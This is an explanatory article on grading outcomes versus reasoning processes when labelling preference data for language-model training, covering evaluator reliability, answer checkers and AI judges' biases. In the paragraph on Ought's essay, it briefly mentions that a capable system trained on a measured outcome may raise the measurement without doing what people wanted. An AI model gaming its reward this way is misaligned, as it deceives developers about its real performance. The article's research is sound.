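# Process-level and outcome-based evaluation for labelling preference data

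## Preference labels, and what it means to grade an outcome or a process

A preference label is a judgement, used to train a language model, that one response to a prompt is better than another, or that a single response is desirable or undesirable. Preference data consists of these labels with their prompts and responses. Developers gather it because nobody can write down a formula for what people want from an answer. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats the labels as a stand-in for that formula and suggests they work because people and AI models find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The preferred response need not be correct. If both responses are wrong, a model can still learn from a careful label that picks the less wrong one.

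A response that has not yet been labelled is a candidate response, and the person or model that scores it or compares it with another is the evaluator. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a large human evaluation for NVIDIA, with some 40,000 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Three to five annotators judged each pair independently. Each chose one of six grades, from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other, or declared neither response valid, and added a sentence or two of justification. Lambert says human data costs hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and notes that many teams new to the method use AI feedback instead.

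The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent example of AI labelling. The developers generated several candidate responses to each prompt and had a second model, gpt-oss-120b, rate most of them for helpfulness from 1 to 10, with a single score meant to cover everything from correctness to creativity. They then paired the highest-scoring response, labelled as preferred, with the lowest-scoring one, labelled as rejected. To avoid mistaking length for quality, they dropped any pair in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. Other datasets mix human and AI labels, and where a problem has a checkable answer, a program can create the labels by pairing a right answer with a wrong one. Lambert writes that the exact balance of human and AI labels behind the latest models is unknown.

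Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA forbade their annotators to use language models. They argue that a dataset can be no more accurate than the model that labelled it, and cite GPT-4's score of 86.0% on RewardBench, which tests whether an evaluator can pick the better of two responses. That figure is out of date. When Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 AI evaluators on the same benchmark in spring 2026 for *Reliability without Validity*, the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 95.6%. It scored only 84.9% on MT-Bench, where the reference labels record which response human experts preferred, so an AI labeller's measured accuracy still depends heavily on how the correct label is defined.

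A developer usually trains a language model to predict text, then fine-tunes it on example instructions with suitable responses, and trains it on preference labels last. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses labelled pairs of responses to train a second model, called a reward model, to give higher scores to the sort of response that evaluators preferred. The language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the language model towards high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *KTO*, doesn't need pairs. It learns from single labels such as a thumbs up or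 thumbs down, so a developer can split *n* pairs into 2*n* separate examples. In experiments on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat DPO. In their standard forms, all three methods use only the evaluator's verdict, not the reasons for it.

### One pair, labelled two ways

Suppose the prompt is "Write 16/64 in lowest terms", and a model has produced two candidate responses.

Response A: "There is a 6 on the top and a 6 on the bottom. Cancel them, which leaves 1/4."

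Response B: "Both numbers divide by 16. That gives 1 on the top and 4 on the bottom, so the answer is 1/4."

The example of the cancelled sixes comes from *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which uses it to illustrate one of six ways a small model reached right answers through unsound reasoning. Cancelling digits is not a valid operation. Cancelling the 2s in 12/24 also gives 1/4, but the correct answer is 1/2.

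Outcome-only grading labels a response by its final answer, or by one overall verdict, without checking the reasoning. Both answers here equal 1/4, so both responses pass. Process-level evaluation also checks the reasoning, and Response A fails that check.

| | Outcome-only grading | Process-level evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Response A (cancels the sixes) | desirable | undesirable |
| Response B (divides by 16) | desirable | desirable |
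| The pair | tie | B preferred |

If Response B instead makes a slip in the division and gets 1/3, outcome-only grading clearly favours the response that cancelled the sixes. That label is fine if the model will only ever be given 16/64. Pairing right answers with wrong ones produces exactly this kind of comparison. The process-level label is harder to settle, because the evaluator has to compare a valid method containing a slip with an invalid method that happened to give the right answer. One evaluator might prefer B, and another might call both undesirable. Looking at the process provides more information, but someone still has to decide how much a bad step weighs against a good answer, and that depends on what the developer wants the model to learn.

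In *Supervise process, not outcomes*, an essay from the research organisation Ought, Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022) argued that people can trust a system without observing how well it performs if they can check that each part of it is the right thing to do. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work, for example, because it followed a well-understood plan and consisted of well-understood modules. Stuhlmüller and Byun preferred this kind of supervision partly because long-range tasks, such as forecasting over decades, offer little or no outcome data to learn from. They also argued that a capable enough system trained to improve a measured outcome will eventually find ways to raise the measurement without doing what people wanted. They were writing about how to build whole AI systems, of which labelling is only a part, and they expected most systems to combine process-based and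 outcome-based supervision. *Thoughts on process-based supervision* records that Holden Karnofsky, who cited their essay in his own writing on AI alignment, credited the idea mainly to Paul Christiano. Uesato and colleagues (2022) and then Lightman and colleagues (2023) compared the two approaches on mathematics problems. OpenAI's account of the later experiments, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, says it is unknown how broadly the results would hold outside mathematics.

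### Four things called "process"

That question has become harder to answer since, because researchers now use the word "process" for at least four different things.

Grading a process can mean looking for flaws in a finished response. In *Less Data, Better Alignment* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model called a process critic reads the prompt and the complete response, looks for reasoning flaws, factual inconsistencies and unsupported claims, and lowers the evaluators' scores when it finds any. "Process" is a slightly loose word for this, since the critic is given only the finished text. The advantage is that the method works as readily on a letter or a summary as on a proof.

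In mathematics, the word more often refers to the correctness of each reasoning step. A step-level evaluator, which researchers usually call a process reward model, judges each step separately. Applied to Response A above, it should pass the remark that both numbers contain a 6 and fail the cancellation. This method requires a response that can be divided into steps.

For software agents, process means the actions. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, give each attempt by a web-browsing agent two separate marks. The process score is the share of available points that the agent earned on a checklist for the task, from 0 to 1. The outcome mark is a yes or no on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that navigates to the right product but meets a login wall before it can add the item to the cart earns full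 process credit and fails on outcome. In the fraction example, bad work led to a good result, so grading the process can give credit to a failed attempt as well as mark down a successful one.

Lastly, "process" can refer to the evaluator rather than to the response. An evaluator often writes a rationale for its verdict, and the rationale may be bad even when the verdict is right. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI evaluator comparing two answers on the causes of the French Revolution. The evaluator picked the better answer because of its structure and declared both factually correct, but the human critique had faulted the worse answer for historical inaccuracies.

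Findings about one of these do not automatically hold for another, as results from Wang and colleagues at Alibaba illustrate. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, they found that models very rarely reached a right answer through invalid reasoning. When models compared pairs of responses, the rationale was flawed in about 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's right verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of those from a smaller model trained specifically as an evaluator. They attribute the difference to guessing, which is easier in a comparison with two possible answers than in a mathematics problem with a great many. The exact percentages deserve some caution because an AI model decided whether each rationale matched a human's critique closely enough, and it could have marked down an evaluator whose reason was sound but different.

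Even when the word is used in a single sense, results on one set of problems may not hold on another. Mang and colleagues, working partly with competition problems, sorted 131 instances of right answers with unsound reasoning into their six types, whereas such cases were nearly absent on MATH-500. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) compared step-level evaluators on planning problems, where the task is to find a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. It found that evaluators trained without planning examples did substantially worse than those trained with them, and that some marked most chains of reasoning as correct.

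### Three things called "reliability"

"Reliable" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean that an evaluator gives the same verdict each time it judges the same responses, that different evaluators agree, or that the labels are right. Label accuracy, the share of labels that match a trusted reference judgement, measures only the last of these. Two evaluators that check only the final answer will both approve Response A every time, so the digit-cancelling will go into the training data even though the evaluators are consistent and agree with each other.

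Raw percentages of agreement can mislead as well, because two labellers will agree fairly often by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the two labellers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

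Suppose two labellers sort responses into "good" and "bad" and agree on 85% of them. If each labels 80% of responses "good", they would both say "good" by chance on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of items and both say "bad" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Chance agreement, $p_e$, is therefore 0.68, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.53. If each labels half the responses "good", chance agreement falls to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, and the same 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.35/0.50 = 0.70. Norman and colleagues found a result similar to the second case on RewardBench, where they randomised which position held the better response. The model Mixtral 8x22B matched the reference on 85.2% of pairs and had a kappa of 0.679.

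The gap between raw agreement and kappa grows as labels become more lopsided. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three AI evaluators answered "false" to nearly every item in one category. Their raw agreement in that category was high, but their kappa was low because they disagreed about which few items to label "true". A common rule of thumb sets the minimum kappa at 0.60, and many textbooks recommend 0.80.

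The three senses of reliability give visibly different results when measured with a correction for chance. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Haldar and Hockenmaier tested the first sense, repetition, by running AI evaluators three times on the same MT-Bench items. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa that can handle more than two sets of labels, was 0.265 for Llama 3.1 and 0.507 for DeepSeek-R1. Norman and colleagues found much more consistent evaluators on the same benchmark with the models' temperature, which controls how random the output is, set to zero. Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent, at 0.992.

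Yet Qwen 3 8B was also the evaluator most swayed by the order of the responses. When Norman and colleagues ran comparisons in both orders, one of the two positions won about 69% of the time, where an unbiased evaluator would show 50%. On JudgeBench, whose reference labels record objective correctness, the model's kappa was 0.289, third lowest of the 21. A fixed bias can make an evaluator's judgments highly repeatable. Yao and colleagues use the same model for all three evaluators in the default version of their labelling method, though they also try others. They ask it to score responses singly, so position bias does not apply directly, but they caution that agreement within one model family is no substitute for human validation.

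Agreement between people is often low too. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports weighted kappas, which count large disagreements more heavily than small ones, of 0.268 and 0.389 for two human-labelled preference datasets. Agreement can look far better after the data is cleaned. For the helpfulness ratings in *HelpSteer2* (2024), the weighted kappa rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the developers removed annotators they distrusted and kept only the three closest annotations of up to five. The *HelpSteer3-Preference* dataset reaches 0.89, also after keeping the three annotations that agreed best. Some of the discarded annotations were surely careless, but others may have reflected honest differences of taste, and measuring agreement after removing disagreements is partly circular.

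A label is easiest to check when the task has an independent answer, as a fraction problem does. For an essay or a piece of advice, the only reference is usually other people's judgement, so label accuracy means agreement with the people the researchers chose to trust.

Many experiments avoid the difficulty by training a model on the labels and measuring its performance. Developers ultimately care about performance, but it is weaker evidence about the labels than it seems, because it also depends on how the training method uses them. Ethayarajh and colleagues could match or beat DPO by using KTO on the same data, without correcting any labels.

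## What outcome-only grading measures, and which errors it lets through

An outcome-only evaluator can check a final answer against a reference, give a whole response one score, or choose the better of two responses. All three methods produce labels with little effort, but they miss different errors.

### Three ways to grade an outcome

Checking against a reference requires only the response's final answer and an answer that someone has already accepted as correct. A program compares the two and returns "right" or "wrong", without checking the working or whether the reference is correct. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, and judged 16 of the reference answers to be incorrect or unphysical. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. One, on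 metal fatigue, required assuming a maximum number of loading cycles. The reference assumed 10 million, but 1 million is an equally standard choice, so a checker would fail a model that used 1 million, however good its reasoning.

For code, a set of tests usually replaces the reference answer. A program runs the candidate code on chosen inputs and passes it if the outputs are right, so code that fails only on untested inputs still passes. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) looked for such gaps in MBPP, a set of short Python problems, by finding code that passed its tests but failed the stricter tests of MBPP+. The grading errors all consist of passing wrong code, and they recur on the same tasks. In these cases the result itself is wrong, not just the reasoning.

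An evaluator that gives one score receives the prompt, the response and usually some criteria, and returns a number. It sees no other response for comparison. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) gave AI evaluators five criteria, including correctness, completeness and clarity, and asked for a single integer from 0 to 100. A score of 60 might mean a correct answer written badly or a wrong answer written well, and a training method that uses only the score treats both cases the same. The evaluator reads any reasoning in the response, but it doesn't have to check each step, and the label doesn't record whether it did.

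In a pairwise comparison, the evaluator reads a prompt and two responses and picks the response it prefers. This avoids the need to keep a numerical scale consistent, but the evaluator never has to establish whether the response it picks is good. As with a single score, it can choose without checking the individual steps or claims.

### How often a lucky answer hides bad reasoning

Suppose that a share $q$ of attempts use sound reasoning and that sound reasoning always gives the right answer. The other attempts are unsound, and each amounts to a random guess among $k$ equally likely answers, only one of which is right. A program that checks the final answer will pass all the sound attempts and one in $k$ of the unsound ones. The share of passing attempts with unsound reasoning is then

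$$\text{hidden share} = \frac{(1-q)/k}{q + (1-q)/k}$$

If $q$ is 0.7, then 700 of every 1,000 attempts are sound. With two possible answers, 150 of the 300 unsound attempts also pass, so 150 of the 850 passes, or 17.6%, hide bad reasoning. With 100 possible answers only 3 unsound attempts pass, and the hidden share falls to 0.4%. It rises again when problems are harder and fewer attempts are sound:

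| Share of sound attempts | 2 possible answers | 4 possible answers | 100 possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 17.6% | 9.7% | 0.4% |
| 30% | 53.8% | 36.8% | 2.3% |

On these figures, a question with many possible answers looks nearly safe. That conclusion depends on unsound attempts being random guesses, which is the weakest of the assumptions. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, use a more realistic expression for the chance that unsound reasoning leads to the right option among $n$:

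$$(1-\lambda)s + \frac{\lambda}{n}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the weight on random guessing, and $s$ is the model's tendency to prefer the right option for some other reason, such as the wrong ones being obviously silly. Adding more silly options lowers the second term but leaves the first high. Guo and colleagues trained models on two-option questions, so a random guess was always right half the time, and varied only the wrong option. After training, Qwen2-7B scored 39.87% with the least tempting wrong options available, 46.98% with the most tempting, and 46.66% with randomly chosen ones, so the main lesson is to avoid very weak ones. These scores don't measure label accuracy, but they fit the formula.

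Models can also find the right answer to an open-ended question without working it out. Mang and colleagues had a small model answer competition problems without any working and collected its 64 most likely answers to each. The right answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. On AIME, one of the four benchmarks, answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the right one 6.4% of the time. Mang and colleagues suspect that the model had memorised some answers, though they describe the evidence as correlational.

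The other assumptions fail too. Sound reasoning can be marked wrong because of a formatting mistake or a faulty reference answer. Attempts also don't divide neatly into sound ones and guesses, because a response can contain an error and recover from it. In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning from a supplied text, 49.5% of reasoning chains with at least one unfaithful step still reached the right answer. Some models relied on a memorised fact instead of the text, and others made a mistake and then corrected it. If 49.5% of unsound attempts succeed and 70% of attempts are sound, the hidden share is 17.5%, regardless of the number of possible answers.

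### What reviewers found behind right answers

The most carefully checked recent figures come from physics, where Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 questions. Of the 154 solutions with a right answer, 24 (15.6%) contained a false step that outcome-only grading would miss. In total, 107 solutions contained an error, so 22.4% of those still ended in the right answer. That is about the success rate of guessing among four or five options, even though the researchers had excluded multiple-choice questions to make guessing harder.

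Physicists read 174 of the 237 solutions. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 debated where the first error was in each of the 237. The lead author then settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. This was necessary for 16 of the 24 hidden errors, so the hidden-error rate is less certain than it looks.

Most of these errors were also minor. Eight were in exploratory passages or were corrected later, seven concerned side claims, and seven were calculation errors that left the requested answer unchanged. Only two solutions lacked a valid argument for their answer. In one, the question asked whether a particular resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when a mute is fitted. The model answered "down" because the amplitude falls. Amplitude is the wrong quantity, but the frequency also falls, so the answer was correct. If only these two solutions are counted,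 the hidden share is 1.3%. Developers can use this figure if they care only whether the argument supports the answer, but they need the higher one if they want every written step to be true.

*Brains vs. Bytes* (Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) reported far worse results in mathematics. Seven evaluators, who were former national-level olympiad medallists or had, or were studying for, a relevant doctorate, read five models' solutions to problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad. On problems with a definite final answer, the models were right between 31% and 63% of the time, but at most 14.3% of any model's right answers came with a fully correct solution, and for three models the figure was zero. The standard was strict, since a solution that omitted a crucial step did not count as correct. The models, which included o1 and DeepSeek R1, are now old, so these rates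 are best read as historical.

In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), people checked right answers step by step and could ignore minor errors that didn't affect the result. The share with flawed reasoning rose with the difficulty of the benchmark, as the formula predicts. Larger models did not always have lower rates. A specialised mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters had a lower rate than a general model with 70 billion, which more often skipped steps or made logical errors.

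Newer models also reach right answers through unsound reasoning. Mang and colleagues gave several of them 32 questions that a small model had answered correctly only through bad reasoning. They found unsound reasoning behind 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. They had picked the questions for this failure, so these rates are not typical.

Automated checks can give much higher figures. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and reports flawed reasoning in 44% to 63% of their right answers. It counts reasoning as flawed when it scores below 0.8 on the paper's own measure, so the result depends on that cut-off. Alibaba's researchers found almost no right answers with flawed reasoning on MATH-500, which is generally harder. Differences between the models may explain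 some of the gap, but the definition of "flawed" probably explains much of it.

How much harm these labels do in training is less clear. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) found that outcome-only training on problems combining images and text raised the share of right answers, but not the share of answers that were both right and consistent with the reasoning given. In the coding experiments of *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, by contrast, the amount of wrong code that earned a reward stayed flat during training, and the models improved despite the faulty tests.

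### When an AI evaluator gives one verdict

An AI evaluator reads the whole response, so in principle it could notice bad reasoning behind a right answer. Yeadon and colleagues asked eight models to find errors in the physics solutions, first without the reference answer and then with it. When the models had the answer, the share of wrong-answer solutions they flagged rose by about 30 percentage points. There was no detectable improvement for solutions that contained an error but reached the right answer. The share of those flagged fell by 8 points, which was within the margin of uncertainty, although the prompt had warned that a correct answer does not imply sound reasoning.

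The researchers then gave seven of the evaluators false reference answers. When they presented a solution's own wrong answer as the certified correct one, flagging was 66 points lower than with the true reference and 39 points lower than with no reference. When they gave a false reference alongside a clean solution, flagging rose by 58 points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the evaluator identified a sound step in the middle of the reasoning as the error. An evaluator can therefore appear to be checking the process when it is mostly comparing answers.

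*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) found a similar effect inside the evaluating model. A simple classifier using the model's internal activations separated valid from invalid reasoning with about 89% accuracy when the valid reasoning led to right answers and the invalid reasoning led to wrong ones. Its accuracy fell below 50% on invalid reasoning that led to a right answer.

Without a reference, an evaluator can be consistent but still poor, as Qwen 3 8B was on JudgeBench. Tiwari had Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B score 300 responses three times each. Llama gave the same score every time for 97.3% of responses, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. Yet their scores had correlations of only 0.275 and 0.340, respectively, with the average score from nine people. On average, Llama overrated the responses by 23 points out of 100 and Qwen by 10. The two models' scores correlated more with each other (0.531)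 than with people's, so the second evaluator would have been a weak check on the first.

Both evaluators are small and dated, and the responses came from a version of GPT-2 far weaker than any model a developer would train today. The nine people agreed almost perfectly (average correlation 0.967), perhaps because GPT-2's failures were so obvious. The correlations shouldn't be taken as estimates for current evaluators.

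Scores can also shift with information that has nothing to do with the response. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether an evaluator's scores depend on who it thinks the author is. To keep writing style out of the experiment, they had ten models each choose 20 items from a list of 200 ready-made story constraints. The same models then scored the selections on a 7-point scale. On average, they scored a selection 0.43 points higher when the prompt called it "your own selection" than when it credited "another language model", regardless of which model had made it. All ten models showed a difference in this direction.

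When no author was named, the evaluators' apparent preference for their own selections disappeared after the researchers excluded two evaluators that barely varied their scores and adjusted for selection quality and evaluator strictness. In a second experiment, labelling research proposals as the evaluator's own raised their overall scores by about 0.2 on a 10-point scale but slightly lowered their feasibility scores. Neither task has a right answer, so these results show that the scores are unstable but not which score is correct. A shift of this size would matter most to a developer who keeps only responses above a fixed score. Leaving out the author is an obvious precaution, though Chae and colleagues did not test whether evaluators react to subtler clues about authorship.

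Choosing between two responses doesn't remove the problem, because the evaluator may prefer the one that merely looks better. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 open-weight models on LLMBar pairs designed so that the worse response was superficially more attractive. Averaged over both response orders, the models agreed with the human labels 45.6% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. Always picking the shorter response would have scored 79.9%. On the benchmark's easy pairs, median agreement was 89%. A small classifier trained on the same models' internal activations reached 84.6% on the difficult pairs, or 68.6% after the influence of length and other surface features was removed. The models' activations therefore contained some information that could have improved the labels but wasn't reflected in their verdicts.

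### The case for grading outcomes

Still, checking the reasoning isn't automatically better, because it can take many more model calls. Mang and colleagues estimate that having a strong model score each step directly would take about 200 calls per problem, for ten solutions of roughly twenty steps, while comparing the ten final answers with a reference can be done without any.

Outcomes are also easier to agree on. In the physics study, the human and AI reviewers agreed on whether the final answer was right for 95.6% of the solutions both reviewed, and on whether the solution contained any error for 79.3%. When both named a first false step, they chose the same one only 51.4% of the time.

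A rule that flags a solution whenever its final answer is wrong would have beaten every AI evaluator that read the reasoning without a reference. Yeadon and colleagues measured this with balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed solutions flagged and the share of clean solutions passed. The rule scores 0.888, compared with 0.844 for the best evaluator, Claude Fable 5, and an average of 0.637 for all eight. It misses all 24 hidden errors but catches all 83 wrong answers and raises no false alarms. This result depends on correct reference answers, and the researchers had repaired the faulty ones first.

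There is a theoretical argument for outcome labels as well. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, treat a response as a sequence of $H$ steps, each with a true reward. A process label gives the reward for every step, while an outcome label gives only the total. They estimate the step rewards from outcome labels by choosing the reward model whose totals best match the recorded ones. They then ask how wrong that model could be about the average total earned by a new policy, meaning a new way of choosing steps. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error is no more than a constant times

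$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of labelled responses and $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of reward models under consideration. $C$ measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, over all situations and actions, of how often the new policy takes an action in a situation to how often that happens in the data. If the new policy often takes actions that are rare in the data, $C$ is large and the guarantee is weak.

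Learning from process labels also needs coverage, so outcome labels require more data by at most a polynomial factor in the number of steps. That can still be a lot of data. Under this bound, with everything else fixed, doubling the number of steps requires eight times as many responses for the same guaranteed error.

The result is surprising because errors on individual steps can cancel out in the total. A reward model might overrate one step and underrate a later one by the same amount. The proof deals with this by using situations that many different routes pass through. If the error before such a point varies between routes, the same later steps cannot cancel it on every route, so some of the totals will be wrong.

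This result assumes that each label is the sum of the true step rewards, that the true reward model is among the candidates, and that the next situation depends only on the current situation and action. Jia and colleagues extend the result to preference pairs and DPO by also assuming that the chance of preferring one response over another follows a standard formula based on the difference in total reward.

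The coverage assumption is a problem for language models. If each token (a word or part of a word) is a step, the current situation is all the text so far, which only one sequence of tokens can produce. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that covering the steps then essentially means covering whole responses, which can be exponentially harder. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found a similar near-equivalence for models that gather data as they learn, again under a coverage condition. But it also constructed a setting in which learning from outcomes takes exponentially more attempts than learning from process rewards.

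The theorem is about how much data a learner needs once the labels measure the right thing, so even where it applies, it doesn't settle whether the labels are accurate. Of the two responses that reduce 16/64 to 1/4, one cancels the sixes. If the true reward penalises invalid steps, the theorem's outcome label for that response already includes the penalty, but a real answer checker gives both responses full marks. Defining the true reward as getting the right answer would make the checker's labels accurate, but then training wouldn't discourage the cancelling.

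Random labelling errors are easier to handle. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) allows for noisy outcome labels if they average out to the true total. Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives the right answer every time, so the error in its label doesn't average out.

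## A critic that corrects the evaluators' scores

An AI evaluator can read a whole response and still miss the bad step behind a right answer. One remedy is to have a separate model look only for flaws and lower the evaluator's score when it finds them. Yao and colleagues included such a critic in DMAPO (Data-centric Multi-evaluator Agreement for Preference Optimization), the labelling method they published in July 2026. Removing the critic appeared to lower the result by 0.26 points on a ten-point benchmark, about three times the method's total gain over the starting model. That is a large effect, given that the method's rules let the critic change very few labels.

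### From four responses to a label

Yao and colleagues took 14,272 prompts from two public datasets, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, and set 5% aside for validation. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, the model they wanted to train, wrote four responses to each of the other 13,559 prompts, or 54,236 in total. Labelling a model's own responses keeps the training focused on things it is likely to write, but the model can't gain knowledge it doesn't have from the labels.

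Three copies of another model, Qwen3-8B, then scored every response from 1 to 10. One scored helpfulness, one factuality and one conciseness. A fourth copy of Qwen3-8B acted as the process critic and graded each flaw it found by severity. A minor flaw, such as redundant phrasing, carries a penalty of 0.05. Incomplete reasoning or weak evidence is moderate and costs 0.10, while a logical contradiction or factual error is severe and costs 0.15. The critic's total deduction, $\delta$, is the sum of the penalties $p_i$, up to a cap of 0.15:

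$$\delta = \min\Big(\sum_i p_i,\ 0.15\Big)$$

The same deduction comes off all three scores. If $s_h$, $s_f$ and $s_c$ are the scores for helpfulness, factuality and conciseness, the adjusted scores are

$$\tilde{s}_j = s_j - \delta \quad \text{for } j = h, f, c$$

A factual error therefore lowers the conciseness score as much as it lowers the factuality score. One severe flaw is enough to reach the cap, so a response with one false claim loses as much as a response with ten. Yao and colleagues set the cap low to keep the critic subordinate to the evaluators. A deduction of 0.15 can change a decision near a threshold, but it is less than 2% of the range of possible scores.

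A gate then turns the adjusted scores into a label:

$$\text{label} = \begin{cases} \text{desirable} & \text{if } \min_j \tilde{s}_j \ge 7 \text{ and } \mathrm{Var}(\tilde{s}) < 2.5 \\ \text{undesirable} & \text{if } \max_j \tilde{s}_j \le 4 \text{ and } \mathrm{Var}(\tilde{s}) < 2.5 \\ \text{discard} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

All three scores must be at least 7, or all three at most 4, so being very concise can't make up for being wrong. The variance measures how much the evaluators disagree. In the published examples, it is the sum of the squared differences from the mean, divided by two. Subtracting the same amount from every score leaves the variance unchanged, so the critic doesn't affect this part of the gate.

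The gate kept 1,871 responses, or 3.45%, of which 951 were desirable and 920 undesirable. Their average adjusted scores were 9.23 and 2.42. Yao and colleagues then trained Mistral on the labels with KTO. For each response, KTO computes

$$r = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

which compares the probability that the model in training gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$ with the probability that the original model gave it. The loss for a desirable response is $\sigma(z_0 - \beta r)$ and for an undesirable one $\sigma(\beta r - z_0)$, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, $z_0$ is a running baseline and $\beta$ is 0.1. Training lowers the loss by making desirable responses more probable and undesirable ones less so. The scores don't appear in the formula. A response that barely passed the gate counts as much as one with three perfect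 scores, and the critic can affect training only by changing which responses get a label.

### When the critic can change a label

Three cases show how much room the critic has:

| Scores | Critic's finding | Adjusted scores | Label without the critic | Label with the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 8, 8 | one minor flaw | 6.95, 7.95, 7.95 | desirable | discard |
| 8, 9, 9 | one severe flaw | 7.85, 8.85, 8.85 | desirable | desirable |
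| 5, 4, 4 | one severe flaw | 4.85, 3.85, 3.85 | discard | discard |

The variance is 0.33 in each case, well under the limit. Slightly redundant phrasing is enough to remove the response that scored 7, 8 and 8. The response that scored 8, 9 and 9 still goes into the training data as an example of what the model should do, even if the critic has found a factual error in it.

If the evaluators give only whole-number scores, the critic can only disqualify responses whose lowest score is exactly 7. Even the smallest deduction does this, while a response with a lowest score of 8 or more stays above 7 after the largest deduction. A response with a highest score of 4 is already undesirable, and a highest score of 5 can't fall below 4.85. Any deduction greater than 0 and less than 1 therefore produces the same labels, so neither the severity of the flaw nor the size of the cap makes a difference.

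Response A in the fraction example, which reduced 16/64 by cancelling the sixes, could easily be labelled desirable despite its invalid method. Suppose the evaluators gave it 9, 9 and 10 because the answer is right and the explanation is short. Even if the critic recognised the cancellation as a severe flaw, the lowest score would drop only to 8.85 and the response would remain desirable. With a lowest score of 7, it would be discarded. Nothing the critic found could get the response labelled undesirable, as a process-level evaluation should label it.

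Yao and colleagues don't say whether the scores are whole numbers, but their results suggest so. All nine scores in their three published examples are whole. The median variance across the 54,236 responses is also 0.00, so at least half of the responses received three identical or nearly identical scores, which would be surprising if the evaluators used decimals freely. The argument also holds for scores in halves or quarters, because the lowest possible score above 7 would be 7.25, which stays above 7 after a deduction of 0.15.

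With scores in tenths or hundredths, a flaw's severity can affect the label. A lowest score of 7.1 would still meet the threshold after a minor flaw but not after a severe one. The critic could also create a few undesirable labels, since a severe flaw would lower a highest score of 4.1 to 3.95. Even then, the critic could change the labels only of responses with scores within 0.15 of a threshold.

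One of the published examples doesn't fit the formula. When asked about the benefits of intermittent fasting, the model's response claimed that it would cure diabetes, prevent cancer and "boost IQ by 20 points". The evaluators gave this response 6, 3 and 7, which average 5.33, but the paper gives an adjusted average of 4.88. That implies a deduction of 0.45, three times the cap. The critic may have found three severe flaws and the code may have added them up without applying the cap, or the figure may be a mistake. The discrepancy makes no difference to this response, which fails both thresholds and has a variance of 4.33. With whole-number scores, an uncapped deduction would have the same effect as a capped one until it reached 1, which would take at least seven flaws.

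The fasting example also shows that the gate's agreement requirement can exclude useful training examples. Few responses deserve the label "undesirable" more, but the evaluators found it fairly helpful and concise, so the model learns nothing from it. By contrast, an explanation of photosynthesis that begins "Plants eat sunlight" scored 3, 2 and 4 and became an undesirable example. Its average fell from 3.00 to 2.85, as the formula predicts.

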